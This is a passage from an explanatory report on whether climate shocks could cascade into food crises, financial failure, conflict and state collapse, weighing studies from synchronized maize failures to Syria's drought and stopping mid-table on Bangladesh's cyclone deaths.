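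The numbers in the table come from *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks* (Tigchelaar, Battisti and colleagues, 2018). Above maize's ideal temperature, yields fall more and more steeply. Once the average summer is hotter than that, an ordinary hot spell destroys more of the crop than it used to, so warming makes harvests smaller and less reliable. The researchers measured how past weather affected yields, then added 2 or 4°C of warming to the same weather. The table shows the chance in any given year that yields in each country's most productive region fall more than 10% below the 1999–2008 average.

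| Exporter | Recent climate | 2°C warmer | 4°C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 69% | 100% |
| Brazil | 1% | 39% | 91% |
| Argentina | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| Ukraine | 3% | 52% | 98% |
| All four in the same year | about 0% | 7% | 86% |

The bottom row is the four chances multiplied together. At 2°C, 0.69 × 0.39 × 0.50 × 0.52 is about 0.07. Multiplying them is valid only if each region's weather is independent of the others'. El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, can bring bad weather to several regions at once, so the true figure could be higher.

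Tigchelaar and colleagues also assumed that year-to-year temperature swings will stay the same size, and they left out changes in rainfall. David Battisti called this "a conservative approach" in *Warmer climate will dramatically increase the volatility of global corn crops* (2018). But they also assumed that nobody will breed more heat-tolerant maize, which makes the results more pessimistic.

The fixed baseline affects the results even more. At 4°C, average American production is 46% lower, so almost every year counts as a loss. Most of the 86% therefore reflects a lasting decline that farmers and traders would see coming for decades, not the sudden shock that a cascade requires. American maize yields have also risen by about a quarter since the baseline period, so a crop 10% below the old average would now be nearly 30% below normal.

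The study measures warming from 1980–1999, when the world was already about half a degree warmer than in the late 19th century, the usual baseline. Its 2°C is therefore about 2.5°C above that baseline, and its 4°C is about 4.5°C. The 7% figure applies to roughly the warming that present policies would bring, and at that rate a joint failure has about an even chance of happening in any decade. The 86% figure applies to warming that is very unlikely this century. The University of Washington's *Warmer climate will dramatically increase the volatility of global corn crops* (2018) described 4°C as the path the world was then on, which may be why the 86% figure became so well known.

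Drought could also cause crops to fail in several regions at once. In *Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events*, Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua (2026) simulated soil moisture in the six main maize regions and looked for years in which the share of the world's maize land in drought beats the previous record by at least 5%. With intermediate emissions, such a year has a 52% chance of occurring between 2026 and 2099, though estimates from individual climate models range from 32 to 80%. In about three-quarters of these droughts, several regions were unusually dry at the same time but none shattered its own record.

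Li and colleagues measured the area in drought, which is a poor guide to how much maize farmers would lose, especially where they irrigate. They also found little drying in Argentina, China and India, so farmers there could make up some of the shortfall.

### How the shock would spread

A joint failure would disrupt trade far more than total supply. Tigchelaar and colleagues estimate that average production in the four exporting countries would fall by 53 million tonnes in their 2°C warming scenario. A loss that large in one year would be about 5% of the world's maize, but 43% of global maize exports in a typical year between 2012 and 2017. Exporters tend to supply their own people and livestock first, so importers would bear most of the shortage.

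Traders and governments would first draw on stored grain. World stocks could cover a loss of this size, but China holds about two-thirds of them and might not sell.

Some of the maize used for feed and fuel could also go to people instead. Animals eat more than half of the world's maize, and American refineries turn about 140 million tonnes a year into ethanol, more than twice the loss. High prices would lead farmers to slaughter animals early, and the US government could relax its rules on blending ethanol into petrol, though it refused to do so after the 2012 drought. Southern Africa could divert a smaller share of its maize, because maize is the staple food there and people already eat much of the crop.

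Export bans would shrink the supply again. During the 2006–08 crisis, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine all banned maize exports, while importing countries made foreign grain cheaper for their own people, which increased demand. Each policy protected the country that adopted it, but together they caused about a ninth of the 83% rise in the world maize price, according to research that Tigchelaar and colleagues cite. For rice, the economists William Martin and Kym Anderson attributed 45% of the price rise to such policies.

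On average, about two-thirds of a swing in the world maize price reaches domestic markets. Families in rich countries would hardly notice a price rise, because grain is such a small part of what they pay for food, but families who spend half their income on food would have to eat less. Governments that rely on imports would have to choose between subsidising food, which uses up foreign currency, and letting prices rise, which risks riots. A government already deep in debt might also run out of money for fuel and medicine.

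### What past food shocks broke

The world has had four large food supply shocks since 2007, and they give some idea of how far such a cascade tends to go.

| Crisis | Main triggers | What broke | What held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | Low stocks, expensive oil, demand for biofuel, export bans | Rice prices roughly tripled, people rioted in dozens of countries, and Haiti's prime minister lost office | World harvests |
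| 2010–11 | Heat and drought in Russia, then a Russian ban on wheat exports | Wheat prices soared, and unrest followed in Mozambique, Tunisia and Egypt | Exports from other countries |
| 2020–21 | The pandemic and lockdowns | Incomes fell, hunger rose, and the disease and its effects killed about 15 million people | Harvests and most food shipments |
| 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine, expensive fuel and fertiliser | Food prices hit a record, and Sri Lanka's president fled the country | Other exporters, and a deal that reopened Ukraine's ports |

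Weather may not have been an important cause of the 2007–08 food crisis. Harvests were poor in Australia and Europe, but good crops in Argentina, Kazakhstan and Russia made up for them, according to *Food price volatility*. *Weather Extremes Shock Maize Production* gives climate shocks a larger role. If weather was only a minor cause, the crisis still supports the pessimists in one respect, because it shows that fear and bad policy can cause a world food crisis even when there is enough food.

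The UK government assessment *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security* (2026) uses the 2010 food crisis, which began with the weather, as an example of a cascade. Heat, drought and fire destroyed 17% of Russia's wheat by the assessment's count, and the crop was about a third smaller than the year before. Russia then banned exports, and world prices jumped. More people in Britain turned to food banks, and unrest grew in several poorer countries. The assessment calls this "one of many factors" behind the Arab Spring, the uprisings that overthrew several governments in 2011.

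Food kept moving through all four crises, partly because the two hemispheres harvest at different times of year and high prices encourage farmers to plant more. Food stocks also made a large difference. They were unusually low in 2007 but much fuller in 2020, when many governments again restricted exports but soon eased the restrictions. The governments that fell had mostly been weak already, which fits Kelman's account of disasters well. Before 2022, Sri Lanka had cut taxes, run down its foreign currency reserves and banned imports of chemical fertiliser, which damaged its rice harvest.

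But none of the four crises involved the main harvests failing together, so they don't show what would happen if the world lost much more food at once. Warming could also bring shocks closer together, and two bad years in a row would be far more dangerous than one because governments would have less time to refill their food stores and pay off debts.

A crisis that cut off farm supplies would make matters worse. *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas* estimates that halving all agricultural inputs, such as fertiliser, would cut world maize production by more than a quarter. If inputs were halved during a severe drought, the losses could far exceed any in recent decades. The death toll would still depend on whether rationing, aid and trade also failed.

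### When insurers withdraw

Some pessimists expect the financial system to fail before the food supply does. Günther Thallinger, a board member of the German insurer Allianz, argued in 2025 that as weather damage grows, insurers raise their prices and then stop offering cover. Banks won't lend against homes that nobody will insure, so few people can buy them and property values fall. Banks then lose money on their existing loans. Thallinger thinks that at 3°C of warming neither insurers nor governments could absorb the losses, and the financial system would stop working.

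Insurers have already pulled back from parts of Florida and California. It is much less certain that a loss of insurance would bring down the whole economy. *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, a 2023 report from the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, warned that without insurance "we will no longer have an economy". Spratt traced its evidence to a remark about basement shops in New York and Mumbai by Thomas Buberl, the head of the French insurer AXA. Spratt points out that many households and small businesses carry on without insurance when they can't afford it. More than half of the world's losses from natural disasters are already uninsured.

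A sudden fall in property values could still cause a banking crisis like that of 2008, when millions of people lost their jobs but nearly every state stayed intact. Spratt notes that American output fell by 30% in the Great Depression and death rates did not rise. But the Depression also helped bring Hitler to power in Germany, so an economic crisis can later cause mass death through its political effects.

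### Where the actuaries' numbers came from

*Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), the actuaries' best-known work, is the source of the figure of four billion deaths that Hallam and others cite. It proposes that governments monitor threats to civilisation much as an insurer monitors its risk of going bankrupt. Its appendix grades outcomes from "limited" to "extreme" and gives each grade thresholds for economic loss, deaths, warming, damage to nature and social breakdown. The extreme grade starts at a 50% loss of GDP, four billion deaths and 3°C of warming by 2050.

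Trust and colleagues explain that catastrophic warming would not immediately be catastrophic for the economy or for human life. They rate the present climate as "severe" and present deaths as "limited". Campaigners read the row as a forecast and concluded that 3°C of warming would kill four billion people. By that reading, 1.5°C would kill more than 400 million people, but the world has roughly reached that temperature without deaths on that scale.

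The death thresholds are percentages of a world population of eight billion. Trust and colleagues adapted their scale from *Climate Endgame*, which also has thresholds at 10% and 25%. Spratt suspects they copied the percentages from the GDP column instead. Trust and colleagues left deaths off their dashboard because so little research exists.

The estimate of a 50% loss of GDP has slightly more support. It comes from a reverse stress test, in which actuaries assume ruin and work backwards to what could cause it. They choose a temperature at which the economy would be worth nothing, draw a curve up to that point and find when half of it would be lost. Spratt notes that other assumptions about the point of ruin could give a loss of 30% or 80%. Even so, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2025) opened its press release by warning that the world "could face a 50% loss in GDP between 2070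 and 2090".

According to climatetippingpoints.info, Hallam says a court trying Just Stop Oil protesters accepted four billion deaths at 3°C as an "agreed fact". ZNetwork's *4 Billion Dead* complained that newspapers had hardly covered it. Spratt explained the problem with the number to people working on Hallam's campaign, but they had already settled on it.

The actuaries' broader argument is stronger than their table. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a loss expected once in 200 years, whereas many governments plan around carbon budgets that have only a 50% chance of meeting their target. Many economic models also leave out tipping points, migration and war. Trust and colleagues compare these omissions to assessing the risk to the Titanic without considering that it might sink. They would start from the highest estimate of economic loss and lower it only as evidence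 comes in. This is a sensible way to decide how much protection to buy, because too little could be ruinous. But the resulting estimates are deliberately high, so they are unsuitable as forecasts.

Later reports in the series take the same approach. *Parasol Lost* covers the cooling lost as air pollution declines, and treats a 15 to 20% fall in world GDP over five years as a plausible stress case, according to Actuarial Post's *Actuaries and scientists call for a Planetary Solvency plan*. Another report, published in April 2026, argues that governments should regard nature as critical infrastructure, according to CIEEM's *New IFoA Report Warns of Nature Loss as a Major Financial Risk*.

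### Britain's security assessment

The British security assessment also considers a "reasonable worst case". The assessment covers the collapse of ecosystems such as rainforests and coral reefs, which people are damaging through farming, fishing and pollution as well as by warming the planet. The UK government drew on scientific literature and the views of 81 experts, but states that the assessment is "not a scientific report".

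The officials have high confidence that every critical ecosystem is on a path to collapse, moderate confidence in their judgments about the human costs, and less confidence in those about security risks, such as conflict between states. They have low confidence in the timing, but see a "realistic possibility", which they define as a 40 to 50% chance, that some ecosystems start to collapse from 2030 and rainforests from 2050. The assessment gives no death toll and does not predict that any society will collapse.

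The UK government had planned to publish its report on biodiversity loss and national security in October 2025 but reportedly found it "too negative", and released it in January 2026 after a freedom of information request, according to *Biodiversity loss poses national security threat, new government report finds*. Nathalie Seddon, an Oxford professor, welcomed the report. In *Ecosystem collapse recognised as a critical national security issue by UK government* (2026), she noted that officials had used the kinds of methods they apply to other major security threats. More than 130,000 people signed a petition for a national briefing on climate and nature risks, and the House of Commons Library (2026) listed a parliamentary debate on the petition for 16 November. The delay somewhat supports the complaint that official bodies play down bad news, but it isn't evidence that a worst-case outcome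 is likely.

The officials are more definite about food. They think prices would almost certainly rise sharply if production collapsed in two or more of the world's breadbaskets. Britain imports 40% of its food and could not feed its population on its own with present diets. It could probably manage by paying more, eating less meat and growing more crops for people. Poorer importers would have much less money to bid for the same grain.

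## Have climate shocks broken states or caused wars before?

Droughts and cold spells probably helped bring down several past states, though usually ones already overstretched or at war, and neighbouring societies often survived the same weather. In modern data, hot years tend to bring somewhat more violence, especially in poor countries, but poverty, weak government and earlier wars matter far more. This record supports the claim that warming will help bring down some states, but gives much less support to the claim that many will fall together.

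### The drought of 2200 BC

The Akkadian Empire ruled much of Mesopotamia (roughly modern Iraq and northeastern Syria) from about 2330 BC and collapsed less than two centuries later. In 1993 the archaeologist Harvey Weiss and colleagues blamed a severe drought, after finding that people had abandoned towns and farmland in northeastern Syria around 2200 BC. *The abrupt climate change near 4,400 yr BP on the cultural transition*, a paper by other researchers, goes much further and attributes the end of Old Kingdom Egypt, and of early civilisations in the Indus valley, Greece and Crete, to the same "catastrophic drought and cooling".

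Lawrence, Palmisano and de Gruchy (2021), in *Collapse and continuity*, tested the idea across northern Mesopotamia and the northern Levant. They estimated population by counting 1,157 settlements from 16 field surveys, tracking 132 towns of more than ten hectares, and adding up 963 radiocarbon dates, on the reasoning that more people leave more datable bones, charcoal and seeds. All three measures fell during the dry period, between about 2350 and 1950 BC.

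That fits Weiss's account, but the decline followed a boom. From about 2650 BC, the radiocarbon dates imply a larger population than predicted by a standard growth curve, which levels off as farmland fills up. Much of the growth was in areas with less than 300 millimetres of rain a year, where crops often fail. Towns had grown rich on wool, and the palace at Ebla alone controlled hundreds of thousands of sheep and goats, which may have overgrazed the land. When the rains weakened, these dry areas lost the most people, while large new towns grew up in wetter western Syria.

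Lawrence and colleagues think that even a small drought could have undone such a system, and that it might have shrunk even without a drought. Published estimates of the drop in rainfall range from 7% to 50%. Their data can't show when or why Akkadian rule ended, because no pottery style reliably marks where the empire governed.

The effects of drought may have spread beyond the driest places. Western Anatolia, the region around Troy, became politically unstable at about the same time, yet *Agricultural adaptations to mid-late Holocene climate change in western Türkiye* finds no sign of severe drought stress in the region's barley. Local rulers depended on long-distance trade, which broke down around 2200 BC, perhaps in a risk cascade that began when drought hit their trading partners farther east.

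### The Classic Maya

Between about AD 750 and 950, Maya kings in the lowlands of what are now Guatemala, Belize and southern Mexico stopped putting up monuments, and most people left their cities. Lake mud and cave deposits record repeated droughts from roughly the same period. Nicholas Evans of the University of Cambridge and colleagues estimated in 2018 that annual rainfall fell by about half during these droughts.

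In 2025 Daniel James and colleagues published a more detailed record from a stalagmite in northern Yucatán, which had grown fast enough for them to tell wet seasons from dry ones. The summer rains that maize depends on failed for at least three years in a row eight times between 871 and 1021, and one of these droughts lasted 13 years.

Climate alone does not easily explain where and when the cities failed. Many southern cities were failing before the first of those eight droughts, and the south is wetter than the north, where Chichén Itzá became a great power in the same period. The southern kingdoms had also been at war with each other for generations. Benjamin Gwinneth of the Université de Montréal and colleagues recently analysed mud from a lake beside Itzan, a Maya town in Guatemala, and found a fairly stable local climate but a steep fall in population at about the same time as elsewhere.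 War, refugees and disrupted trade could have spread the crisis to Itzan from places that did run short of water.

Drought was probably one important cause, among several, of the loss of the southern Maya cities. The Maya survived, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today.

### The crisis of the 17th century

The written record is much better for the 17th century, when the Thirty Years' War killed millions of people in central Europe, the English executed their king, and China's Ming dynasty fell. These events happened during a cold phase of the Little Ice Age, a period of slightly lower temperatures between the late Middle Ages and the 19th century.

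David Zhang and colleagues made the best-known case for blaming the cold in *The causality analysis of climate change and large-scale human crisis* (2011). They collected 14 data series for Europe from 1500 to 1800, including grain yields, grain prices, wages, body height, famines, epidemics, wars and population. They proposed that cold reduces harvests, smaller harvests raise prices, and hunger leads to unrest, war, migration and disease. For each link, they tested whether the supposed cause came before its effect and helped to predict it. The series moved in the expected order, with farming responding to the cold almost at once and much of the social damage following years or decades later. They concluded that cooling between 1560 and 1660 was the "ultimate cause" of the crisis.

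The chain is plausible, since most Europeans lived close to subsistence. But three centuries of European history contain only one long cold phase, so the 14 series aren't 14 independent tests. Anything else that built up slowly over the same decades, such as population, religious division or army size, would also correlate with the crisis. A test of whether one series helps predict another can't rule out a third factor that caused both.

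Chinese records show a similar rise in risk. *Climate change affected the spatio-temporal occurrence of disasters in China* uses reports from 1368 to 1911 and finds that locust outbreaks and famines tended to follow droughts. On average, though, the researchers were more likely to find an earlier disaster behind a given one than a later one following it. Many droughts and floods therefore passed without setting off anything worse. The Ming dynasty fell in 1644 after years of drought, but it was also short of money and fighting rebels at home and the Manchus on its border. The Manchus' Qing dynasty then grew stronger through several more cold decades.

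### Societies that coped

Historians face two difficulties in generalising from such cases. The first is that a rough match in dates is weak evidence, as *Beyond megadrought and collapse in the Northern Levant* stresses, because droughts and failing states are both common. Better dating can help. The Hittite Empire, which ruled much of what is now Turkey, collapsed around 1200 BC, while the whole region was gradually becoming drier. *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc* (Manning, Kocik and colleagues, 2023) used ancient timber to identify a run of exceptionally dry years at just that time. Stored grain might have carried the empire through one failed harvest, but probably not through three. The second difficulty is that drought was not the only pressure, even here. *Earliest millet cultivation reflects steppe connections, dietary flexibility, and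 resilience* also lists population movements, unstable trade and earthquakes for the palace states of Greece, which fell in the same period.

The other difficulty is selection. Researchers go looking for a climatic cause when a society falls, and seldom look for droughts that a society survived. Someone who studied only fatal car crashes would overestimate how often crashes kill. Degroot, Anchukaitis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a rigorous understanding of societal responses to climate change*, accept that climate has sometimes had destructive effects, but they criticise this bias and examine populations that survived and often thrived. They identify five ways in which people did so:

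- They exploited new opportunities. In the sixth century, for example, wetter winters helped farmers in dry parts of the eastern Roman Empire.
- They had energy supplies that could withstand the change.
- They drew on the resources of trade and empire.
- They reformed their institutions.
- They moved, or changed how they lived.

The Dutch Republic had its golden age during the cold that supposedly caused Europe's general crisis. Its merchants imported Baltic grain and profited when harvests failed elsewhere. A country can therefore prosper during a climate shock, but its way of coping may depend on other people going hungry.

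Wider surveys also count against a simple link. *Climate determinism reborn* (2025) cites the historian Peter Frankopan, who shows that similar climate shifts had very different results depending on politics and economics, and that empires fell in many kinds of weather.

Luke Kemp, who led the *Climate Endgame* paper, has since written *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025), a history of collapse in which he puts most of the blame on rulers. The book draws on a database of more than 440 societal lifespans over the past 5,000 years. States lasted 326 years on average, and the largest only 155, according to Kirkus Reviews. Publishers Weekly's review sums up the cause of breakdown as "out-of-control oligarchy". On this view, elites take more and more from everyone else until the society is too brittle to survive a shock such as a drought or an invasion.

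Kemp also argues that collapse was often good for most people, who no longer had to pay taxes or fight for their rulers. His modern example is Somalia, which he considers better off without its dictatorship despite the warlords who followed. But written history mostly records what the powerful lost, so there is little evidence about everyone else. Where the population fell steeply, his claim can only hold for most survivors, because the people who died in the transition could not benefit from it.

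### What carries over to the present

Past states were poorer and depended far more on the weather than most countries do now. Most people farmed, and rulers collected much of their revenue in crops or from people who sold crops, so a failed harvest reduced the food supply, the budget and the army's rations at once. Farming is now only about 4% of the world economy, and a country with money can import food. Ancient cases therefore exaggerate the danger to rich countries, but they are more relevant to poor ones. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, point out that some societies that collapsed were about as economically developed as many poor countries are today.

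The present is more dangerous than the past in two ways. The Little Ice Age cooled the world by a few tenths of a degree, whereas present policies lead to 2.5 to 3°C of warming, most of it within a single century. No farming society has lived through a global change that large and fast, so the societies that coped with earlier shocks faced milder ones. Modern societies also depend on one another and on complex supply chains. A Maya farmer who left a failing city could still grow maize, but few people in a modern city could feed themselves if trade and electricity stopped. Kemp himself thinks a collapse now would be far worse than earlier ones, partly because of this dependence and partly because several states have nuclear weapons.

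### Do hot years bring more conflict?

Modern statistics avoid some of the problems of ancient history, because researchers can observe many countries over many years. Hsiang and colleagues pooled 60 studies of climate and violence, from assaults to civil wars. Comparing hot countries with cool ones would prove little, since Nigeria and Norway differ in so many ways. They therefore used studies that compare each place with itself at different times, with a model of this form:

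conflict = β × climate + (a constant for each place) + (a constant for each period) + error

The constant for each place accounts for lasting differences such as geography and colonial history, and the constant for each period accounts for changes that affect everyone, such as the end of the Cold War. β then measures the change in conflict when a place is hotter or drier than it usually is.

They expressed the results per standard deviation, a measure of ordinary variation. About one year in six is hotter than average by at least that much. For each standard deviation towards warmer or more extreme conditions, the median estimate was a 4% rise in violence between individuals and a 14% rise in violence between groups. All 27 modern estimates for temperature linked hotter conditions to more violence. A follow-up paper, *Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2014), put the average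 effects of heat at 2.4% for violence between individuals and 11.3% for violence between groups.

These percentages are relative increases in a risk that is usually small. Suppose a country has a 2% chance of civil war each year. Hsiang and colleagues' average effect of temperature on group violence, 13.2%, would raise that to about 2.3% in a hot year. They expected most inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050, which would raise the risk to between 2.5% and 3.1%. Across dozens of fragile countries and several decades, that could mean many extra wars, though any one country would still have about a 97% chance of avoiding civil war in a given year.

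The calculation assumes that people respond to lasting warmth as they do to a single hot year. They might instead adjust, or the damage might build up. Hsiang and colleagues argue against the idea that people adjust, because they found links between climate and violence over periods from an hour to a thousand years. They found no strong link between climate and civil war in rich countries, where civil war is rare.

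Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues (2014), in *One effect to rule them all?*, disputed the whole exercise. The 26 researchers made three objections:

- **The studies overlap.** Of 22 studies of modern violence between groups, 19 include African countries, often in the same decades, so they are partly counting the same wars.
- **The outcomes differ too much to average.** The sample mixes land seizures, riots and civil wars, and heatwaves with heavy rain.
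- **The selection favours strong results.** The pooled analysis left out several later studies that contradicted earlier ones. It also took a single climate measure from each study, in many cases the one with the largest effect.

They then repeated the analysis for civil conflict alone, included all the main climate measures and looked at conflict in the period after the unusual weather. The median effect shrank to 3.5%, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

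This result is better evidence against a consensus than evidence that heat is harmless. If hot weather causes fighting in the same year, a model that includes only effects in the following year will miss much of it. Buhaug and colleagues also tested same-year effects. The estimate rose somewhat but was still indistinguishable from zero, and the uncertainty was wide enough to include large effects in either direction. They also warned against relying on their own average because they doubt that one number can describe such different conflicts.

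### What the rival experts agreed on

In 2019 members of the opposing camps tried to resolve what they could of their disagreement. For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) recruited 11 leading scholars, including Burke and Buhaug, who New Security Beat says had been among the most vocal opponents in the debate. Each scholar was interviewed for six to eight hours, and then all 11 met for two days. They considered only armed conflict within countries.

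Experts interviewed for "Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict" (Nature, 2019) gave best estimates that climate had influenced between 3 and 20% of conflict risk over the past century. They ranked it low on a list of 16 causes and rated it the most uncertain. Four causes stood out as more important: low economic development, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of war.

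| | Average estimate | Range across experts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of past conflicts in which climate substantially raised the risk | 5% | 0–15% |
| Chance that about 2°C of warming would substantially raise the risk | 13% | not given here |
| Chance that about 4°C of warming would substantially raise the risk | 26% | 10–50% |

If the chance rises evenly with temperature, the experts' average estimate at 3°C would be about 20%. The experts assumed that societies stay as developed as they are now, so their estimates would be too high if the poorest countries' economies grow and too low if they shrink. They also thought that spending to address known causes of war could probably reduce the climate-related part of the risk, though less reliably at 4°C.

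Hendrix (2019), one of the 11, described the result as a fivefold increase in risk under "business-as-usual" warming of 4°C. That figure appears to come from dividing 26% by 5%, but the 5% is a share of past conflicts and the 26% is a probability that future risk will rise substantially, so their ratio doesn't measure growth in the number of wars. Present policies are also not expected to lead to 4°C of warming. Hulme pointed out in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage* that the study also blurs "climate" and "climate change". The estimate of 3 to 20% includes ordinary droughts and hot years that would have happened without greenhouse gas emissions.

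The experts didn't consider wars between countries, and nobody has data on how nuclear-armed states would behave in a world 3°C warmer.

### Syria

People who think climate change already causes wars most often point to Syria. Steel and colleagues also use it as their example of local collapse. The argument is that warming made a severe drought more likely, the drought drove farmers into the cities, and the crowding and unemployment there helped to start the uprising of 2011.

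The best-known evidence is *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent* (2015), by the climate scientist Colin Kelley and colleagues. They found that the wider region had been getting drier and hotter for decades, with no obvious natural cause, and that climate models produce a similar trend when greenhouse gases increase. They concluded that human influence had made a three-year drought this severe two to three times more likely, and that the drought had "a catalytic effect" on the unrest.

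In *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*, Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017) checked each step of the argument linking climate change to the war. Northeastern Syria did have an exceptional drought in the winter of 2007–08, when Qamishli got 25% of its usual rain and Deir ez-Zor got 12%. But the winters before and after were no drier than many others in the past 60 years, and Aleppo, Damascus and Homs had above-average rain over the three years as a whole. The drying trend was based on data from 25 weather stations across 15 countries and territories. Only five of them recorded a significant decline in rainfall, and just one of those was in Syria.

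This rebuttal is strongest on rainfall, but Kelley and colleagues also argued that hotter weather dries the soil, an effect rain gauges can't measure. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Syria’s Drought Likely Its Most Severe in More than 900 Years* describes a later study that supports the view that the drought was highly unusual, though rarity alone doesn't show what caused it. Warming may well have made the drought worse.

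The evidence on migration is much weaker. The popular claim that drought displaced 1.5 million people goes back to one Syrian official quoted in a humanitarian news report. Selby and colleagues suspect the official meant people affected by the drought. The usual estimate from the UN and the Syrian government was 40,000 to 60,000 families. The table shows Selby and colleagues' rough calculation of what changed Syria's urban population between 2003 and 2010.

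| Source of change | People |
|---|---|
| Births minus deaths in towns and cities | +1.5 million |
| Refugees from Iraq | +1.5 million |
| Ordinary migration from the countryside | +1 million |
| Workers no longer travelling to Lebanon | +200,000 |
| Extra migration from the northeast in 2008–09 | +200,000 to 500,000 |
| Emigration | −450,000 |

The northeastern migrants made up between 4 and 12% of the growth, and drought was only one of their reasons to leave. In May 2008 the government ended fuel subsidies, and the price more than quadrupled overnight. A year later it ended fertiliser subsidies too. Most wheat in the worst-hit province grew on irrigated land, so many farmers depended more on affordable fuel and fertiliser than on rain. A severe late frost also damaged the 2008 crop.

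The last step, from drought migration to revolt, has almost no direct support. The first protests of 2011 took place in central Damascus. When the revolt spread to Dara'a, a southern town with near-average rain, local leaders demanded political freedom, the dismissal of officials, cheaper fuel and the repeal of restrictions on land sales, but didn't mention drought or migrants. Selby and colleagues interviewed 32 Syrian refugees in Jordan who had worked in farming, and only one recalled northeastern migrants taking part in the early unrest. The sample is small and the interviews took place more than three years later, but supporters of the theory had quoted only one displaced farmer.

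Hendrix (2017) found the case for a human influence on Syria's drought convincing and the link from drought to war unproven, which is a fair verdict. Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues have themselves written that it is "impossible to know" whether the drought was a primary or substantial factor. Selby and colleagues don't claim to have proved that climate played no part, and they left out the possibility that droughts abroad contributed by raising bread prices. Still, Syria is too doubtful a case to show that warming has already brought down a state. The war in Darfur, Sudan, which commentators once called the first climate war, is also a doubtful case, because critics later found that no drought had directly preceded the fighting.

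### Do people flee a worsening climate?

The Syrian war forced more than half of the country's 22 million people from their homes. Droughts and heat usually have a smaller and less predictable effect on migration, and most of the people who move stay in their own country.

Moving costs money and bad harvests reduce income, so low migration can be a sign that people are trapped in greater danger. Cristina Cattaneo and Giovanni Peri studied 115 countries between 1960 and 2000 and found that rising temperatures increased emigration from middle-income countries but reduced it from the poorest ones. Hélène Benveniste and colleagues projected in 2022 that moderate climate change would cut emigration among the world's lowest earners by more than 10% by 2100, because they would be too poor to leave. In 2025, they found that responses to extreme weather depend on age and education, so a national total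 can hide some groups leaving more often and others staying put.

Migration also depends on the type of disaster. Clark Gray and Valerie Mueller followed rural households in Bangladesh for about 15 years and found that floods had only a modest effect on long-term moves, while crop failures had a strong one. People often return after a flood. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre counted a record 45.8 million movements within countries because of disasters in 2024. But at the end of that year, only 9.8 million people were still living away from home because of a disaster, compared with 73.5 million because of war and violence.

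The best-known projection of climate migration, from the World Bank's 2021 *Groundswell* report, estimates that up to 216 million people in six regions could move within their own countries by 2050 because of slow changes in the climate. The largest number, 86 million, would be in sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers divided each region into small squares and modelled how attractive each square would be to live in, given its crops, water supply and exposure to rising seas. They ran the model with and without climate change and counted the difference in where people live as climate migration.

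The 216 million figure is based on the now-retired RCP8.5 scenario and unequal economic development. With low emissions and more equal development, the estimate falls to 44 million. Using RCP8.5 distorts projections for 2050 less than projections for 2100. The model also leaves out most rich countries, people who cross borders and people who flee sudden disasters, so 216 million isn't an upper limit on all climate migration.

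Even the high figure is about 3% of the population of those regions, spread over three decades. China has absorbed around 300 million rural migrant workers while growing richer, but its factories needed them. A city in the Sahel that receives farmers fleeing failed crops may have neither jobs nor water for them, and the country's government may already be fighting an insurgency.

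## How well have people adapted so far, and where does adaptation stop?

Storms and floods kill a much smaller share of the people in their path than they did a few decades ago, even though the world has warmed. Hot days have also become less deadly in some rich countries. Warnings, shelters, air conditioning and higher incomes explain much of this. But people have made far less progress protecting crops and property from the weather, and some of the poorest and most war-torn countries have hardly become safer.

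### Deaths from disasters

EM-DAT, an international disaster database, records about half a million deaths a year from natural disasters in the 1920s and a few tens of thousands a year in the 2010s, even though the world's population nearly quadrupled. A handful of catastrophes dominate the early totals behind this decline, which optimists often quote. A single Chinese drought accounts for about three million of the roughly five million deaths in the 1920s. For the Chinese floods of 1931, EM-DAT lists 3.7 million deaths, while some historians put the toll below half a million.

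Some of these disasters also had political causes. EM-DAT lists the Bengal famine of 1943 as a drought, but Vimal Mishra and colleagues reconstructed the region's soil moisture, found no severe drought, and blamed government policy. Part of the long decline in deaths therefore reflects fewer man-made famines rather than better protection from the weather.

Later figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters* cites a World Meteorological Organization finding that deaths from weather and climate disasters fell almost threefold between 1970 and 2019. The organisation counted about 556,000 deaths in the 1970s and 185,000 in the 2010s. But one cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people, and without it, deaths fell by only about 28%. Because the population grew, the risk per person still fell by around 60%.

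Deaths are more informative when divided by the number of people in the path of a hazard. Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, did this for seven kinds of hazard. They found that between 1980–89 and 2007–16, the average death rate fell by a factor of 6.5 and the rate of economic loss by a factor of nearly five. They also found that vulnerability falls as wealth rises, most steeply at the lowest incomes, so poor countries have been catching up with rich ones. But the death rate in low-income countries is still 4.4 times as high as in high-income ones, according to ClimateChangePost (2019).

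Research on single hazards mostly agrees. Deltares' *New evidence* reports that storm surges now kill a much smaller share of the people exposed to them in growing coastal megacities. In 2024, Sebastiaan Jonkman and colleagues found that the average flood kills fewer people than in the 1970s. The share of exposed people who died had fallen in middle- and high-income countries but risen in low-income countries, which casts doubt on whether the poorest are still catching up.

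Disaster databases also miss many deaths, because they mostly record people who die during the event or soon after. Rachel Young and Solomon Hsiang estimated in 2024 that the average tropical cyclone in the United States leads to between 7,000 and 11,000 extra deaths over the following 15 years, compared with 24 in official counts. People lose income, savings and medical care, and some die earlier as a result. If storms do similar long-term harm elsewhere, falling death counts exaggerate how much safer people have become.

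### How Bangladesh reduced cyclone deaths

The 1970 cyclone struck the low-lying coast of the Ganges delta, then part of Pakistan and now Bangladesh. Storms there have since become far less deadly.

| Cyclone | Deaths in Bangladesh | Protection at the time |
|---|---|---|
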